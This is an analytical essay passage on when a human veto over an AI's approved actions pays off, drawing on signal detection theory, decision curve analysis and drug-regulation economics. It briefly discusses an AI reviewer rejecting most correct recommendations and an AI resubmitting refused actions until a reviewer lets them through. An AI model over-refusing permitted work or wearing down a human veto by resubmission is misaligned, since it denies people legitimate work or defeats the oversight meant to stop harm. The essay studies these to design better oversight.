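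A reviewer could easily make the same mistake when an AI starts screening their cases. Suppose the human with d′ = 1 previously reviewed the 12,000 raw candidates from the earlier example, of which 1,000 were harmful. Their best cut-off at R = 20 was about −0.1. If they kept that cut-off when reviewing the 10,000 actions the AI had approved, they would refuse more than half of the good ones and lose about 3,600B. The AI's approval is evidence that an action is safe, so the human needs more evidence of harm before overruling it.

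### Would a stricter AI be a better buy?

The main alternative to a human veto is a stricter AI, and a veto with a positive net benefit can still be the worse of the two. Suppose the AI in the running example could lower its own cut-off, stopping 30 more harmful actions and blocking 300 more good ones. The human also stops 30 harmful actions but blocks 495 good ones. That is 16.5 good actions blocked for each harmful one stopped, compared with 10 for the AI's extra refusals. At R = 20, the stricter AI gains 300B and the human gains 105B, before subtracting the cost of any review.

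The number of good actions the AI must block to stop more harmful ones depends on its sensitivity. The AI in the earlier example passed 90% of good candidates and 10% of harmful ones. If its evidence is normally distributed, its d′ is 2.56, and it would have to block about 423 more good actions to stop another 30 harmful ones. This is more than 300 but fewer than the human blocks.

At R = 20, if the AI used the cut-off that is best when it decides alone, it would stop 35 more harmful actions and block 520 more good ones, for a gain of 182B. It would then approve 9,380 good actions and 65 harmful ones. If the human still refused 5% of the good actions and 30% of the harmful ones, the veto would go from gaining 105B to losing about 80B. For the veto to help, the human would have to be less suspicious. Raising their cut-off from 1.64 to 2.33 would turn the loss into a gain of about 54B.

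In *Systems with Human Monitors*, Sorkin and Woods (1985) studied this dependence in aircraft flight decks, power plants and automated factories. In their model, an automatic detector alerts a human operator, who examines the data and confirms or rejects the alarm. Designers usually chose the cut-off that gave the best results for the detector alone. Sorkin and Woods showed that this cut-off is not the best for the detector and the human together. The cut-off determines which cases reach the human, and the right cut-off depends on what the human will do with them.

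In the example above, the AI should be slightly more lenient when a human will check its approvals, because the human will stop some of the additional harmful actions this lets through. Adjusting both cut-offs together gains the AI and the human only about 6B more than having the AI set its cut-off first. But this calculation ignores the extra work for the human. Sorkin and Woods conclude that designers can gain much more by considering the operator's workload when they set the detector.

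*Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025) reports an experiment that supports allowing for workload. Participants classified targets on a simulated radar screen under time pressure, while an automated system decided which targets to refer to them. Results were significantly better when the system used the observed data to choose referrals than when it relied only on models of the human and the machine.

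Even with both cut-offs in the right place, a weak human may add little to a strong AI. In *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, Meyer and Kuchar (2020) calculated the best combined sensitivity (d′) of a human and a machine that gives a yes-or-no signal, assuming their errors are independent. A human and a machine with d′ = 1 each can reach about 1.3 together, but adding the same human to a machine with d′ = 2 raises the combined d′ to at most about 2.06.

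The human in that model may overrule the machine in either direction, so a human with only a veto can help even less. Part of the problem is that a yes-or-no signal doesn't show how sure the machine is. If the human could combine the machine's full reading with their own evidence, the limit would be 2.24. Showing reviewers the AI's risk estimate may therefore help more than showing them only its approval, provided they use the estimate well.

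The best reason to keep the human veto is that the human might know something the AI doesn't. Lowering the AI's cut-off makes it refuse actions it already rated as doubtful. To stop a harmful action it had rated as perfectly safe, the AI might have to refuse almost everything, while a person who knew about a cancelled contract or a change of plan could refuse that one action. An organisation should test the human and a stricter AI on the same actions, then compare the good actions each one blocks.

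A second AI could also do the reviewing, but it might be too suspicious. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, asked five AI models to check restaurant recommendations against a user's requirements and a set of customer reviews. Half the recommendations broke one requirement, and the evidence of this was always visible. Together, the models rejected more than 99% of the faulty recommendations. But one model also rejected 58% of the correct ones, and 96% when the recommendation came with a detailed account of how it had supposedly been checked.

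In the running example, using that model as the reviewer would cause a net loss of about 3,740B at R = 20, even if it caught all 100 harmful actions, because it would refuse 58% of the good ones. At that R, a reviewer that catches every harmful action is worth having only if it refuses no more than about 20% of good actions. However, the detailed accounts barely affected two Anthropic models. Labelling each customer review with the restaurant it described also sharply reduced the wrongful rejections.

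### Do people move their cut-offs far enough?

A reviewer can move the cut-off in the right direction but not far enough to make the veto worthwhile. If the human with d′ = 1 starts at the neutral cut-off of 0.5 and moves halfway to the best one, stopping at 1.3, the veto loses about 194B. It produces a net gain only if they move more than two-thirds of the way.

Psychologists call this kind of shortfall "sluggish beta". Meyer and Kuchar found it in studies of factory inspection, dental X-rays and military target detection, where people moved their cut-offs too little when the payoffs or the frequency of targets changed. People also gave too little weight to reliable automatic warnings, and kept responding to warnings unrelated to the state of the system. Giving a reliable AI too little weight is the more worrying mistake for a veto, because it leads a weak human to overrule a better judge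 too often.

*Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude* reports a more recent test with about 200 people in each of five conditions. The conditions included changes in what people expected to see and in the rewards for different answers. On average, people moved their cut-offs in every condition, but never far enough to earn the most.

People with poor evidence need to shift their cut-offs the most, and they may also fall furthest short of the best position. *Suboptimal but intact integration of Bayesian components during perceptual decision-making in autism* found that people's cut-offs were further from the best position when the images they judged had lower contrast. The shortfall was similar in people with and without autism. Lynn and Barrett report more encouraging results. When people judged whether faces looked angry, those with lower sensitivity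 did lean more strongly towards the answer that the payoffs or the base rate favoured, and people whose cut-offs were closer to the best position earned more points.

Lynn and Barrett also note that people adapt more easily to how common something is than to the payoffs. *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* explains that these two factors affect the cut-off separately and that their effects add together. For the human with d′ = 1, the rarity of harmful actions raises the best cut-off by 4.6, while a cost ratio of 20 lowers it by 3.0. A human who considered only rarity would refuse almost nothing and give up the possible gain of 95B, while one who considered only the costs would refuse over 99% of good actions and lose about 7,840B. Warning reviewers about the damage an AI could do, without telling them how rare harmful actions are, could therefore lead them to refuse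 far too many good actions.

Stronger incentives may not solve the problem. In the experiments in *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory*, participants had little or no useful memory to rely on, and one kind of error had especially serious consequences. They could have avoided that error by following a simple rule, but in the first experiment they made it at least 25% of the time on average, despite feedback after every trial. Results were similar in the second experiment, which used a financial penalty. Most participants kept using information they knew was useless, which suggests that a reviewer with no real evidence of harm will still refuse some actions because of how they look.

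Asking people to set the cut-off directly may help. *Human online adaptation to changes in prior probability* compared people who chose between two answers with people who selected a cut-off for the same kind of evidence. Both groups adjusted too little when the probabilities changed, but the group that selected a cut-off adjusted more. An organisation could similarly ask reviewers to estimate the chance of harm and have software refuse the action if the estimate is above 4.8%, the threshold at R = 20. This would depend on reviewers being able to tell a 2% chance from a 6% one, which the organisation would have to check by comparing their estimates with what happened.

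## How can a veto be judged when the costs are disputed?

Two people can agree on how often a reviewer is right and still disagree about whether to keep them. In the running example, a human refuses 30 of 100 harmful actions and 495 of 9,900 good ones. A finance manager who thinks a harmful action loses ten times what a good one gains would scrap this veto, while a safety officer who thinks it loses 100 times as much would keep it. Medical statisticians handle such disputes with decision curve analysis. They calculate a test's net benefit at every ratio of loss to gain that a reasonable person might hold, and compare it with the net benefit of treating everyone and of treating no one.

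The method uses the threshold probability in place of the cost ratio. A doctor may be unable to say how many times worse a missed cancer is than an unnecessary biopsy, yet know how likely cancer would have to be before they ordered one. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. The odds at 20% are 1 to 4, so he must regard a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. By the same reasoning, a manager who would stop any AI action with at least a 1% chance of doing harm must regard allowing a harmful action as 99 times as bad as blocking a good one.

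### From tornadoes to biopsies

*The numerical measure of the success of predictions* (Peirce, 1884) gives a formula for the average profit from tornado forecasts that is close to net benefit. It counts a profit for each tornado correctly forecast and a loss for each false alarm. As Böttcher and Felder point out, Peirce did not consider places where tornadoes are so common that people should take precautions without waiting for a forecast. The equivalent for a veto is an AI that makes so many harmful mistakes that even the actions a human approves should not go ahead.

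*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) covers both situations, building on a paper the two published in 1975. A doctor should neither test nor treat if the disease is unlikely enough, and should treat without testing if it is likely enough. A test is worth doing only when the probability of disease falls between these two thresholds, which depend on the test's accuracy and risks and on the benefits and risks of treatment.

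For an AI's approvals, the "disease" is harm and the "treatment" is refusal. At R = 20, the human in the running example is worth consulting when between 0.83% and 6.4% of the approvals are harmful. Below that range the AI should act alone, and above it nobody should act on its approvals. In the running example 1% of the approvals are harmful, which is just above the lower limit.

Pauker and Kassirer took the costs as given and varied the probability of disease. In *Decision curve analysis*, Vickers and Elkin (2006) instead took the frequency of disease from the data and varied the threshold probability, so they needed only each model's predictions and whether each patient had the disease. They tried the method on models that predict whether prostate cancer has invaded the seminal vesicles, and found the range of thresholds over which each model was useful.

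In *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* (2016), Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg use an invented example in which a test acts as a veto. A hundred men have raised levels of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein in the blood, and would normally all have a biopsy. Twenty-five of them have a high-grade cancer. If doctors used a new blood marker to decide who needs a biopsy, they would skip 28 biopsies, including 25 unnecessary ones and three that would have found one of these cancers.

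A urologist who would do at most ten biopsies to find one such cancer counts a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. The three missed cancers then count as 27 unnecessary biopsies, slightly more than the 25 avoided, so this urologist should ignore the marker. A urologist who would do at most five biopsies counts the missed cancers as 12 unnecessary biopsies, fewer than the 25 avoided, and should use the marker.

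### The running example at different cost ratios

The table gives the net benefit (harmful actions stopped − good actions blocked × B/C) for 10,000 AI-approved actions, assuming reviews are free. Never refusing is the baseline, so it scores zero. Refusing everything stops all 100 harmful actions and blocks all 9,900 good ones.

| Cost ratio R | Threshold probability | Human veto | Never refuse | Refuse everything |
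|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | −19.5 | 0 | −890 |
| 20 | 4.8% | +5.25 | 0 | −395 |
| 100 | 0.99% | +25.05 | 0 | +1 |
| 200 | 0.50% | +27.5 | 0 | +50.5 |

The veto is the best of the three policies when R is between 16.5, the break-even value found earlier, and about 134. That range includes R = 20 and R = 100. At R = 10 the veto blocks too many good actions, so never refusing is better, and at R = 200 it lets too many harmful ones through, so refusing everything is better. The upper limit comes from the 9,475 actions that the human approves. Refusing those as well would stop another 70 harmful actions and block another 9,405 good ones, which is worth doing only when R exceeds 9,405/70, or about 134.

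As a probability, this band runs from 5.7% down to 0.74%. The upper limit is the share of blocked actions that were harmful (30 of 525), and the lower limit is the share of allowed actions that were harmful (70 of 9,475). Böttcher and Felder show that the limits take this form for any free and harmless test.

A review is useful only if someone would act on the result. Before the review, every action has a 1% chance of being harmful. A refusal raises that chance to 5.7%, and an approval lowers it to 0.74%. The finance manager, who would block an action only if its chance of harm were above a threshold of 9.1%, would let even the refused actions through. Someone with a threshold of 0.5% would stop even the approved ones. The review changes the decision only for people with thresholds between 0.74% and 5.7%.

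The veto is the best of the three policies throughout this band, even though 94% of the human's refusals are mistakes. Above the band, the veto is still better than the AI alone, but the human lets through too much harm for acting to be worthwhile. The organisation should then stop acting on the AI's approvals or find a better check.

A veto inside the band may still be worse than another available check. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) describe an imaginary test in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* that finds 40% of high-grade prostate cancers and wrongly flags 10% of men without one. If one man in ten has such a cancer, the test beats both biopsying everyone and biopsying no one at thresholds from about 7% to 31%. But a statistical model based on several markers does better than the test at every threshold they consider reasonable for a biopsy.

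### How wide the band is

In general, the lower limit of the band is (1 − h)f/(hc), and the upper limit is (1 − h)(1 − f)/(h(1 − c)). Dividing the upper limit by the lower one gives the width:

width = c(1 − f)/(f(1 − c)).

In the running example, the band's width is about 8, so its highest cost ratio is about eight times its lowest. The width doesn't depend on the harmful share, so a better AI moves the band without changing its width. If only 0.1% of the AI's approvals were harmful, the same human would be worth having from R = 166.5 to about 1,356.

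The next table shows the band for each of the four reviewers compared earlier, again with 100 harmful actions in 10,000. The last column shows each veto's largest possible gain over the better of the two simple policies, which occurs at R = 99.

| Catch rate and false-veto rate | Band of R | Width | Largest advantage, in harmful actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 1% | 9.9 to 109 | 11 | 9 |
| 30% and 5% | 16.5 to 134 | 8.1 | 25 |
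| 60% and 50% | 82.5 to 124 | 1.5 | 10 |
| 50% and 50% | none | 1 | 0 |

At R = 99, the AI's approvals do as much harm as good. The band of any reviewer who does better than chance includes this point, but a very weak reviewer's band extends only slightly to either side of it. The reviewer who catches 60% of harmful actions and blocks 50% of good ones is useful only to people who think the AI is just worth using or just short of it. The random reviewer has no band, because a random veto helps only above R = 99, where refusing everything is better still.

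The veto's largest possible advantage over the better simple policy depends on c − f, the catch rate minus the false-veto rate. In the running example this difference is 25 percentage points, so with 100 harmful actions the advantage is at most equal to the harm from 25 of them. A reviewer can therefore have a wide band but only a small advantage within it, like the one who catches 10% of harmful actions and blocks 1% of good ones, a difference of 9 points.

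Statisticians call the width formula the odds ratio, and CAWCR calculates it as about 45 for Finley's 1884 tornado forecasts. People whose estimates of the cost of a missed tornado differed by a factor of 45 could therefore all have done best by following his forecasts, provided that their estimates fell within the band.

Reviewing takes time, which narrows the band from both ends. Vickers and Elkin allowed for this by asking how many patients a doctor would test to find one case if the test were perfect. For example, a doctor who would do at most 30 scans to find one high-grade cancer should subtract 1/30 of a cancer for each scan. A manager might have a perfect reviewer read at most 1,000 AI proposals to stop one harmful action. Reviewing 10,000 proposals then counts as much as ten harmful actions, and the band in the running example shrinks to between about 25 and 118.

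### When the organisation has to act

Refusing everything is not always an option. For example, a company that has handed its payments to an AI can't quickly stop paying its suppliers. When refusing everything isn't an option, the only alternative to the veto is to let the AI act alone, so the upper limit on R disappears and the veto is worthwhile at any R above 16.5.

The company should still check that stopping is impossible. At R = 200, the AI alone would lose 10,100B over 10,000 actions. The veto would cut the loss to 4,595B, but the company would lose nothing if the AI didn't act.

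At slightly lower stakes, the veto can make an otherwise useless AI worth using. At R = 100, the AI alone loses 100B, so an organisation without a reviewer should switch it off. With the human from the running example, the AI gains 2,405B. An organisation that judged the AI only on how well it acts alone would miss this gain.

### Requiring two approvals, one or a majority

Böttcher and Felder extend the calculation to several tests. They define the incremental net benefit of a set of tests as the gain over the best decision without testing, minus the costs and harms of the tests. Doctors can combine the tests with the AND rule, the OR rule or a majority rule.

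One example uses two blood tests for prostate cancer. The free-to-total PSA test finds 91% of cancers and clears 40% of healthy men. The human kallikrein 2 test finds 51% and clears 78%. Requiring both tests to be positive finds 46% of cancers and clears 87% of healthy men, while requiring only one finds 96% and clears 31%. The table gives the best policy when a biopsy helps a man with cancer 2.85 times as much as it harms a man without it.

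| Chance of cancer before testing | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Below 12% | No test and no biopsy |
| 12% to 27% | Biopsy if both tests are positive |
| 27% to 44% | Biopsy if the free-to-total PSA test is positive |
| 44% to 63% | Biopsy if either test is positive |
| Above 63% | Biopsy without testing |

Doctors should require two positive results when few patients need a biopsy, but one is enough when most do. Sah and Stiglitz reached the same conclusion about approving projects when the reviewers' approval rates are fixed. Under the AND rule, which requires both tests to be positive, the order of the tests doesn't affect which patients have a biopsy. Starting with the kallikrein test is cheaper, though, because it is negative more often, so fewer men need the other test.

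A majority rule uses a third test only when the first two give different results. For colorectal cancer, Böttcher and Felder combine two stool tests with a colonoscopy. No single test finds more than 93% of the cancers or clears more than 96% of healthy people. A majority of the three would find 95% and clear 98%.

An organisation could use a majority rule by allowing refused actions to be appealed. Suppose a second human, with the same catch rate and false-veto rate, reviews the 525 refusals in the running example, and an action is stopped only if both humans refuse it. If their errors are independent, they stop nine harmful actions and block about 25 good ones. At R = 10, the net benefit is +6.5, compared with −19.5 for one human. The appeal is better than a single human's veto until R reaches about 22. Above that, the harm from the 21 harmful actions released on appeal outweighs the benefit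 of the good ones recovered.

Böttcher and Felder also assume independent errors, and they warn that real tests may be correlated, as the two rounds of the stool test were. If two human reviewers' errors are correlated to a similar degree, an appeal will save far fewer good actions than if their errors were independent. The band for a single veto avoids this problem, as long as the organisation measures c and f only on actions that the AI has approved.

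### Objections to net benefit

The most obvious objection is that the exchange rate between harmful and good actions is subjective. Vickers and colleagues answer that it is enough to agree on a range of reasonable rates. In their example, a urologist would do a biopsy at a 10% risk. The urologist knows colleagues who would go as low as 6%, but rules out anything below 5%, partly because about 4% of biopsies cause an infection. Some older patients might refuse a biopsy unless their risk was at least 15%, but few would refuse at 20%. The reasonable range is therefore 5% to 20%.

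Managers could choose a range for an AI in the same way, by asking how many good actions they would give up to stop one harmful one. If their answers ran from 20 to 100, the veto in the running example would be the best of the three policies for all of them, so they wouldn't need to agree on an exact number. If the answers ran from 10 to 50, they would only need to settle whether the number was above 16.5. Someone who can't give even a rough answer also can't say whether a 3% chance of harm is a reason to refuse.

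Net benefit also depends on what the analyst counts. *Decision curve analysis revisited* (Rousson and Zumbrunn, 2011) distinguishes between the net benefit for treated patients and for untreated patients, and defines an overall net benefit. At R = 20, the human's refusals are worth 5.25 harmful actions, while the actions they let through are worth about 400. The difference between two reviewers is the same whichever of these the analyst reports, so the choice affects how large the difference looks but not which reviewer is better. A reviewer whose refusals were worth 10.5 would seem twice as good if the analyst reported the value of refusals, and about 1% better if the analyst reported the value of the actions let through.

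The comparison also favours the policy with the highest average result even if its lead is not statistically significant. Vickers and colleagues defend this in their 2019 guide with the example of someone hurrying home who has records of two bus routes, one averaging 30 minutes and the other 35. The person should take the route with the lower average even if the difference could be due to chance.

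That is sensible when both options are equally easy to choose, but introducing a veto takes money and effort. If the 100 harmful actions in the running example were a sample, the human's true catch rate could easily be between 21% and 39%, and the lower limit of the band between about 13 and 24. At R = 20 an organisation might want more data before hiring reviewers, but at R = 50 it could go ahead. For this kind of uncertainty, Vickers and colleagues (2023), in *Decision curve analysis: confidence intervals and hypothesis testing for net benefit*, recommend estimating the probability that a test is beneficial and the value of collecting more information.

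An estimate can also be too optimistic because the analyst used the same data twice. Vickers and colleagues (2008) describe a model that predicts disease in 500 patients from 20 random numbers. The model would typically score about 0.70 when tested on those same patients, on a scale where 0.50 is no better than chance. An organisation that tried out many reviewers and kept the best would make a similar mistake if it didn't test that reviewer on new actions.

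Another weakness is that the band treats the reviewer's error rates as fixed. Mungan makes this criticism of Pauker and Kassirer's thresholds in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*. Many tests give a reading on a scale, and the best cut-off on that scale changes with the probability of disease. Doctors who ignore this will test too few patients.

The same is true of a human who can become more or less suspicious. At R = 10, if the human in the running example used the best cut-off for those stakes, they would stop about seven harmful actions and block about 45 good ones, for a net benefit of +2.3 instead of −19.5. At R = 200, they would refuse more than half of all good actions, for a net benefit of about 62, compared with 50.5 for refusing everything. These figures assume normally distributed evidence and a human who moves the cut-off all the way to the best point, which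 people rarely do.

Decision curves for prediction models also assume that people act on their stated thresholds. Vickers and colleagues acknowledge that an anxious doctor may order a biopsy even when the predicted risk is low, and suggest also studying how a test affects actual decisions. This matters less for a veto if c and f come from real refusals. It matters more if reviewers only estimate the chance of harm and software applies the threshold, because a reviewer who ranks actions perfectly but gives estimates ten times too low would then stop very few of them.

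The choice is harder when the curves for two policies cross within the reasonable range, so that different people are right to prefer different policies. *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models* (Quintana, Schmid and colleagues, 2025) suggests averaging net benefit over the range, giving more weight to the thresholds that more people hold. In its comparison of rules for judging how dehydrated a patient is, two newer models had higher averages than the World Health Organization's guidelines.

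When managers disagree about costs, the average value of a veto can depend on the unit used. Suppose one manager has a cost ratio of 10 and another has a ratio of 30. In the running example, the veto's average net benefit is −3 when measured in harmful actions, but +105B when measured in terms of B, the gain from a good action. The first calculation assumes that the managers agree on the loss from a harmful action and disagree about B, while the second assumes that they agree on B and disagree about the loss. They should therefore find out whether they disagree about the gain or the loss before taking an average.

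## What does it cost to block a good action?

The calculations so far assume that a mistaken refusal loses B, the whole gain from a good action. The actual loss may be smaller or larger, depending on what happens next. Suppose an AI orders parts for a factory, and a good order gains $1,000 on average. If a manager refuses an order on the last day of a discount, the factory may lose the whole gain. If the order goes through a day later, the factory loses only the value of having the parts a day sooner. Someone might instead buy a substitute at a higher price. But if the part was for repairing a leak, the leak will keep doing damage until someone fixes it.

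For each outcome, the table shows how the veto's break-even R in the running example would change if every mistaken refusal ended that way.

| What follows a mistaken refusal | Cost of the refusal | R needed |
|---|---|---|
| The factory loses the whole gain | B | 16.5 |
| The order goes through late, costing $100 | 0.1B | 1.65 |
| A substitute costs $300 more | 0.3B | 4.95 |
| A leak continues, doing $3,000 of damage | 3B | 49.5 |

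Mistaken refusals will have mixed outcomes. If 10% of them lost the whole gain, 70% caused a delay, 15% led to a substitute and 5% left a leak running, the average loss would be 0.365B and the veto would break even at R = 6. The leaks would account for about two-fifths of that loss. An organisation can therefore learn a lot about it by following up its refusals, especially refusals of urgent actions.

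Review also delays the good actions that the human approves. If the delay reduces each action's value by 1% of B, the 9,405 good actions approved in the running example lose about 94B in total, nearly as much as the 105B that the veto gains at R = 20. Some delays also help, because new information may arrive in the meantime.

### When the AI can ask again

The break-even value of 1.65 assumes that the good actions go ahead later while the harmful ones stay stopped. That won't be true if the AI can resubmit whatever the human refuses. To stop a harmful action, the human has to refuse it every time. If the reviews are independent, the action goes ahead within n tries with probability 1 − cⁿ. At c = 30%, that is 97.3% after three tries.

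The next table applies this to the running example at R = 20. The last column assumes that each resubmission of a good action loses 0.1B through delay, and that delaying a harmful action has no benefit.

| Tries allowed | Harmful actions stopped | Good actions blocked | Value if delay is free | Value if each delay costs 0.1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 495 | +105B | +105B |
| 2 | 9 | 25 | +155B | +108B |
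| 3 | 2.7 | 1.2 | +53B | +1B |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.1 | +16B | −36B |

A second try has the same effect as the appeal to another reviewer, discussed earlier. It does no damage at R = 20 but does a lot at higher stakes. At R = 50 it cuts the gain from 1,005B to about 425B, even if delay does no harm. By the third try, the veto stops almost no actions, good or harmful.

A person who sees an identical proposal twice will probably give the same answer, so real reviews are unlikely to be fully independent. They are closer to independent when the AI rewords the proposal or a different person reviews it.

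Academic conferences have a similar problem with authors who keep resubmitting rejected papers. *A System-Level Analysis of Conference Peer Review* (2023) considers several rules that give a conference "institutional memory", such as limiting the number of submissions, changing the standard for later rounds, or counting a paper's old reviews alongside its new ones. In one extreme case, where authors know exactly how good their papers are, the conference does best by rejecting every paper a fixed number of times without reading it. Presumably only authors with good papers would put up with the wait, but the delay would not deter an AI that loses nothing by waiting.

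Counting old reviews makes sense for AI actions because an earlier refusal is still evidence that the action is harmful. In the running example, an action that the human approves at the first attempt has a 0.74% chance of being harmful, compared with 4.3% for one that the human refuses and then approves. A new proposal deserves a fresh review only if it changes whatever made the first one suspicious, for example by correcting the account number on a payment.

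### How many useless drugs should a regulator approve?

Drug approval is a useful comparison because economists have tried to measure the harm of blocking good drugs. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) holds the veto. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated how much risk of approving an ineffective drug the agency should accept.

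Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) set out the method in a working paper with the same title. They assume that a drug has an even chance of working, and that a drug that doesn't work has harmful side effects. They put the harm of approving an ineffective drug at 0.07 per patient, on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death), using American data on the harm done by medical treatment. The harm per patient of rejecting an effective drug is the severity of the disease, which they calculate from the same data on deaths and disability. They multiply both figures by the number of patients, add the harm caused by the trial itself, and find the trial size and pass mark with the lowest expected total harm.

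In the table, R is the harm from approving a useless drug divided by the gain from approving an effective one. This ratio equals 0.07 divided by the severity of the disease.

| Disease | Severity | R | Best rate of approving useless drugs | Effective drugs rejected at that standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 0.10 | 27.9% | 1.2% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 0.14 | 16.6% | 1.3% |
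| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 0.58 | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.4 | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.4 | 1.2% | 1.8% |

The usual standard allows a trial to approve 2.5% of useless drugs, whatever the disease. By this calculation, that is far too strict for pancreatic cancer and too lenient for prostate cancer. In the published version, Isakov and colleagues put the ideal rate at 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. Montazerhodjat and Lo also calculated that a trial approving 2.5% of useless drugs and 90% of effective ones would be ideal for a disease with a severity of only 0.02 and about 17,500 patients. They point out that these conventional error rates came from other industries, particularly manufacturing, where rejecting a good product does much less harm.

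In one model of clinical trials, delaying an effective drug does more harm than the risk of rejecting it by mistake. Each additional patient per arm postpones the drug for everyone, which the model assumes does 0.004% as much harm as rejecting it outright. The best trial for a prostate cancer drug has 2,414 patients per arm, so the delay loses about 9.7% of the drug's value, while the risk of mistaken rejection loses only 1.8%. The best trial for pancreatic cancer is less than half that size, because waiting does more harm when the disease is severe.

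The results for severe diseases depend on a generous assumption about B. The model sets the harm of rejecting an effective drug equal to the full severity of the disease, as if the drug would have cured it. Many cancer drugs only extend life by a few months. If an effective drug removed a tenth of the burden of pancreatic cancer, the best error rate would be much closer to the 4.5% that Montazerhodjat and Lo calculate for a form of viral pneumonia with a severity of 0.07 and a similarly small number of patients.

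Rejecting a good drug harms patients less when they have other treatments. *Optimising the Trade-Off Between Type I and Type II Errors* (2024) contrasts fatal diseases with high blood pressure, for which doctors already have many drugs. *Leveraging Patient Preference Information in Medical Device Clinical Trial Design* suggests that people with a serious, fast-moving illness may accept more uncertainty to get earlier access, while those with a milder condition and other treatments may prefer to wait for better evidence.

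A more lenient standard could also attract worse drugs. A company with a useless drug will profit from a trial, on average, if the error rate (the chance that such a drug passes by luck) times the reward for approval is more than the trial costs. With a $1 billion reward and an error rate of 27.9%, the company would expect to earn $279 million before paying for a $50 million trial. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) recommends an error rate of about a quarter of the ratio of trial cost to reward, which would be 1.25% here. It cites an estimate that companies abandon 30,000 candidates for every drug they submit to a final-stage trial. If a lenient standard led companies to test many of those candidates, the assumption that half of drugs work would no longer hold.

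Regulators have become more flexible about the standard. According to *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026), draft FDA guidance allows some trials that don't aim for a fixed rate of false approvals. The company and the FDA must agree to this in advance, and the company must justify the design by testing it against a wide range of scenarios.

### The dispute over delayed drugs

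Economists have long argued about what is lost when drugs are blocked. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects, the US Congress required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. It also removed the time limit on the FDA's decisions. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that the number of new chemical drugs fell from an average of 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 in 1963–70. His model, based on earlier demand for prescriptions and doctors' services, predicted about 41 a year without the new law.

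Peltzman estimated that consumers lost $300 million to $400 million a year in benefits from drugs that never reached the market, and about $50 million from weaker price competition. Using expert ratings, he put the savings from buying fewer ineffective drugs at $56 million to $139 million. Overall, he thought the law affected consumers like a 5% to 10% tax on their drug purchases. These figures leave out drug safety, which he studied separately.

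His most serious charge was that the law had blocked drugs almost indiscriminately. He believed an arbitrary quota on new drugs would have had similar results, which implies a veto ratio close to 1. His own data suggest a slightly better ratio. Among the drugs the American Medical Association had evaluated, he classed 16 of 80 from before the law as doubtful, compared with 9 of 94 from after it. If those shares applied to all new drugs and the law caused the whole decline, it kept out about 81% of doubtful drugs and 56% of effective ones, a veto ratio of about 1.5. The difference between the two shares was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

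Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis* describes how officials and politicians responded. At Senate hearings in 1973, the FDA argued that the number of important new drugs had stayed steady for 22 years and that Americans could get treatment as good as any in the world. But the pharmacologist William Wardell compared the drugs available in Britain and the United States and concluded that American caution had done more harm than good. In 1974 the director of the FDA's Bureau of Drugs conceded that some of the drugs unavailable in the United States offered modest improvements in effectiveness, safety or convenience.

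Two of those missing drugs show how hard it is to value a substitute. Practolol and oxprenolol were heart drugs sold in Britain, and the FDA considered a similar drug, propranolol, an adequate alternative. But some patients with asthma or heart failure couldn't take propranolol and might have been able to take the others. However, Seidman notes that further side effects were discovered after the two drugs went on sale in Britain.

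The FDA approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972, and a single reviewer may have caused much of the delay. Several FDA staff told Seidman that this reviewer had the power to block the drugs and thought there were already enough drugs on the market.

Peltzman probably attributed too much of the decline to the law. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, point out that he attributed the whole gap between predicted and actual drugs to regulation. Researchers might have been running out of easy discoveries, and thalidomide could have made companies and doctors more cautious regardless of the law. To separate these causes, Grabowski and his coauthors compared the United States with Britain, which had looser rules in the 1960s. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United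 States and threefold in Britain. They estimate that regulation multiplied the average cost of a new American drug by 1.8 to 2.3 and caused more than a third of the total increase.

### Losses without visible victims

Organisations tend to undercount the cost of blocking good actions because they rarely see it. When a regulator approves a dangerous drug, reporters can interview the victims and Congress can ask who was responsible. Patients who die for lack of a drug usually never learn that it could have saved them. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), a commentary that calls for faster approvals, says they lie in an "invisible graveyard". Seidman quotes an FDA commissioner who could find no congressional hearing into the agency's failure to approve a drug but said hearings criticising approvals were too frequent to count.

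The same thing could happen with AI. At R = 10, the veto in the running example cuts the damage from harmful actions from 1,000B to 700B, but the human also blocks good actions worth 495B, so the veto loses 195B overall. A manager who sees only the damage from harmful actions will think the veto saves 300B.

People may also prefer refusal when they can see the possible harms of both choices, because of omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal or greater harm caused by failing to act. In *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (1990), the psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people whether they would give a hypothetical child a vaccine that could itself be fatal. Many were reluctant even when the disease was much more likely to kill the child than the vaccine was. These were imagined choices, so they don't show how strong the bias would be in someone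 who reviews AI actions every day.

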